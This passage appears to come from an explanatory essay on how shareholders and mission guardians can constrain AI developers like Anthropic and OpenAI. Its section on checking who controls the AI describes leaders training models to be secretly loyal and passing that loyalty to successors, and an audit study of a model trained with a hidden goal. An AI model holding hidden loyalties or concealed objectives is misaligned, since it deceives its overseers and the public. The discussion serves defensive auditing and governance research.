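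*Limits on new shares.* In an earlier example, a controller took $540 billion from the other shareholders by selling himself new shares at half their value. Giving every shareholder the right to buy new shares at the same price, in proportion to their existing holdings, would prevent this. But the other shareholders would need $675 billion to buy their part. Delaware companies don't have to offer this right unless their charters require it.

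*Rights to sell back.* OpenAI's investors in 2024 could reportedly demand a refund if it didn't restructure, and they got the restructuring they wanted. Such rights are less useful against a company without cash. An investor in the software company ThoughtWorks tried to make it buy back preferred shares for about $67 million, but a Delaware court refused in 2010 because the company didn't have the funds available. A developer with transformative AI would have plenty of money, so the difficulty would be setting the price. A right to sell at a fixed price is worthless once the shares rise above it, and the market price would be low if investors expected never to receive dividends. The contract could instead set the price at 15 times yearly earnings per share. Buying back 5% of the shares would then cost 75% of a year's profit, so the company would need a yearly limit on buybacks.

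*Directors.* The lead investor in a start-up's funding round usually gets a seat on the board, and investors often hold vetoes over major decisions. Public shareholders could get seats too, as in Italy, where the law reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for a candidate put forward by minority shareholders. A single director can demand information and object to a suspicious deal, but can't force the rest of the board to pay a dividend.

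*Expiry dates.* A charter could end a founder's extra votes after, say, ten years. The hypothetical developer in the first section gets 95% of its value from dividends paid after that point, so outside shareholders would gain voting power just as the large payments were due to start. Before then, the founder could use the extra votes to move valuable assets elsewhere or merge the company into one with a different charter. At Anthropic, ending the founders' votes wouldn't be enough to give outside shareholders control, because the trust would still elect most of the directors.

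Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law makes many of these terms possible by letting a company sign a contract that requires a shareholder's consent before the company takes particular actions. But courts have barely tested such contracts, and Weiss notes that other shareholders could sue directors for signing or even honoring one.

### What large partners get

Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with another $20 billion if certain conditions were met. After Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, $10 billion of that financing remained, according to Zinner. Start-up investors often hold back money this way, because a company that expects another payment has reason to keep them happy. People who bought shares in the public offering paid the whole price at once, so they have no remaining payment to hold back.

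Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. As a supplier or lender, Broadcom would be paid before any shareholder. So would the companies that will lease computing and infrastructure to Anthropic. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put these future leases at $417 billion.

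| Protection | Who has had it | Do buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares get it? | Would it work once the firm needs no more money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money back first in a sale | Most start-up investors | No | Only if someone sells or closes the firm |
| Payments set by contract | Microsoft, from OpenAI's revenue | No | Yes, until the contract ends, if courts can enforce it |
| Holding back part of the money | Google, from Anthropic | No | No |
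| A right to a refund | OpenAI's 2024 investors | No | Yes, if the price is high enough |
| Choosing a director | Lead investors in start-ups | Only if the founders deadlock | Partly |

Public buyers could in principle demand the same protections, but each is too small to negotiate alone and must either accept the terms offered or not buy the shares. A stock exchange or a regulator could require better terms from every company, although founders might then keep their companies private or list them elsewhere.

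### Checking who controls the AI

A payout rule would be useless if one person could use the company's AI to escape the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a company's leaders might train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The paper's recommendations include outside audits for hidden loyalties and stronger security against insiders.

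xAI has already had a small failure of this kind. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and said it would publish them and stop staff from changing them without a review.

Published instructions are only a start, because training can also give a model goals that its instructions don't mention. An auditor would need to examine:

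- the written specification, the training data and any instructions added later;
- the list of people who can change these, and a record of every change that nobody can edit alone;
- whether the model in use is the one that the auditor tested;
- the versions that only staff can use, which may have fewer restrictions.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data, failed. Outside auditors would therefore probably need access to a developer's most valuable secrets, which is a real drawback. A chief executive who wanted to hide something would also try harder to fool the auditors than the researchers tried to fool the teams.

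Audits could continue even after a company stopped needing new money. Someone would still have to require them and act on the findings, and a controller could replace an auditor he had hired. Having the government hire the auditor would be better, unless the government also wanted to misuse the AI.

Audits would be more useful in combination with a payout rule, because an AI that obeyed the law couldn't help the board break it.

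### Whether shareholders should have more power

Stronger rights for shareholders could make a developer less careful. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call listed companies' tendency to lose their social aims "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder plans to raise profits by cutting an AI developer's safety work, and offers $10 a share above the market price. Someone with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling. They might give up $1 million to prevent the resulting harm, but if their decision has only a one-in-10,000 chance of changing the result, refusing to sell is worth only $100 to them. So they sell, and so do others who think the same way. Directors who fear such a bid may cut the safety work themselves.

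*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people by weakening ordinary shareholders while giving large stakes to employees and technology partners, whom it calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can cripple the company by leaving. In the year or so to early 2024, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion, so its staff had a great deal to lose. Sam Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

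The chapter presents its account of OpenAI's crisis as partly speculative. Employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him, not because they held shares. But if the account is right, a firm that takes votes away from outside shareholders will still face pressure for profit from people who have better ways to get paid.

Developers could instead reward staff for safety. Under one option in the chapter, employees would receive more shares if the company avoided accidents over three years and fewer if it didn't. This would require a way to measure safety, and the worst dangers might appear long after the three years ended. Companies could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds tied to the company's social goals. One type never has to be repaid if the company meets those goals, and another turns into shares if the company abandons them, which dilutes the other shareholders. According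 to the chapter, private start-ups probably couldn't find enough buyers for such bonds. Anthropic can now offer them to the public, but it would need a great many buyers willing to lose money to support its social goals.

#### Why mission guardians give in

Weiss reaches a similar conclusion about guardians like Anthropic's trustees, whose job is to put the public first. Even those with perfect motives may give in to an investor, technology partner or founder whom the company can't do without.

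In Weiss's example, a start-up could add a safety feature that makes its product worth 10 points more to society. Its investor doesn't want to wait. If the start-up doesn't release the product at once, the investor threatens to let it fail, which would make the company worth zero to society.

| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
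|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company fail | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in because an imperfect product is better for society than none. The argument is theoretical and assumes that the guardian believes the threat. An investor with billions at stake might not let the company fail, so a stubborn guardian could do better than a reasonable one. Weiss also points out that outsiders usually understand the technology less well than founders, and may block harmless products or miss dangerous ones.

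Investors can't influence a developer by threatening to withhold money once it has plenty of its own. Transformative AI could therefore free a mission guardian from financiers, just as it would free a controller from shareholders. Founders would keep their influence longer if the guardian still needed their help to understand and run the AI.

More power for shareholders also wouldn't necessarily mean more power for ordinary investors. In 2023, almost 90% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups came from deals that included corporate investors. In a survey of 79 corporate investment units, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. If Google could vote its Anthropic shares, for example, it might vote for Anthropic to spend more on Google's computers.

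Shareholders' existing powers over guardians also protect profit more than safety. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports that Anthropic's trust agreement let large, long-standing groups of stockholders sue the trustees. They would presumably sue trustees who cost them money, but not trustees who approved a profitable but unsafe product. Anthropic's kill switch has the same bias toward profit.

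### Paying shareholders or stopping for safety

A guaranteed payout to shareholders can make it too expensive for a board to withdraw a model. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in cash and normally earns $60 billion a year. After a worrying test result, its directors want to withdraw its best model for a year, which would turn the profit into a $20 billion loss. If the company also owes shareholders a fixed $30 billion, it will need $50 billion that year, $10 billion more than it has. If it instead owes them half its profit, it pays them nothing that year and ends with $20 billion. Payments tied to profit therefore make it easier for a board to afford caution than fixed payments or a share of revenue do, though a controller can avoid them more easily.

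The directors might be able to break the promise and pay damages, but the damages could be as large as the original payment. A charter could instead let them postpone payments during a safety pause. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying a $30 billion payment by one year costs shareholders about $2.7 billion in present value, and interest on the delayed payment could make up for that.

A controller who wanted to keep the money would then have a reason to keep reporting new dangers. To prevent this, an outside body could be required to confirm each danger, and the company could be barred from buying back shares, expanding its data centres or making deals with insiders until it had paid what it owed. The outside body would face the same pressures as Anthropic's trustees, and shareholders would have to trust its judgement about technology that few of them understand.

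Payouts could also make a developer safer. Money paid to shareholders can't be spent on a larger model, so a company that had to hand over half its profits would probably develop its AI more slowly. But if only one developer made that promise, its rivals could outspend it, leaving its shareholders with a claim on the profits of a company that was falling behind.
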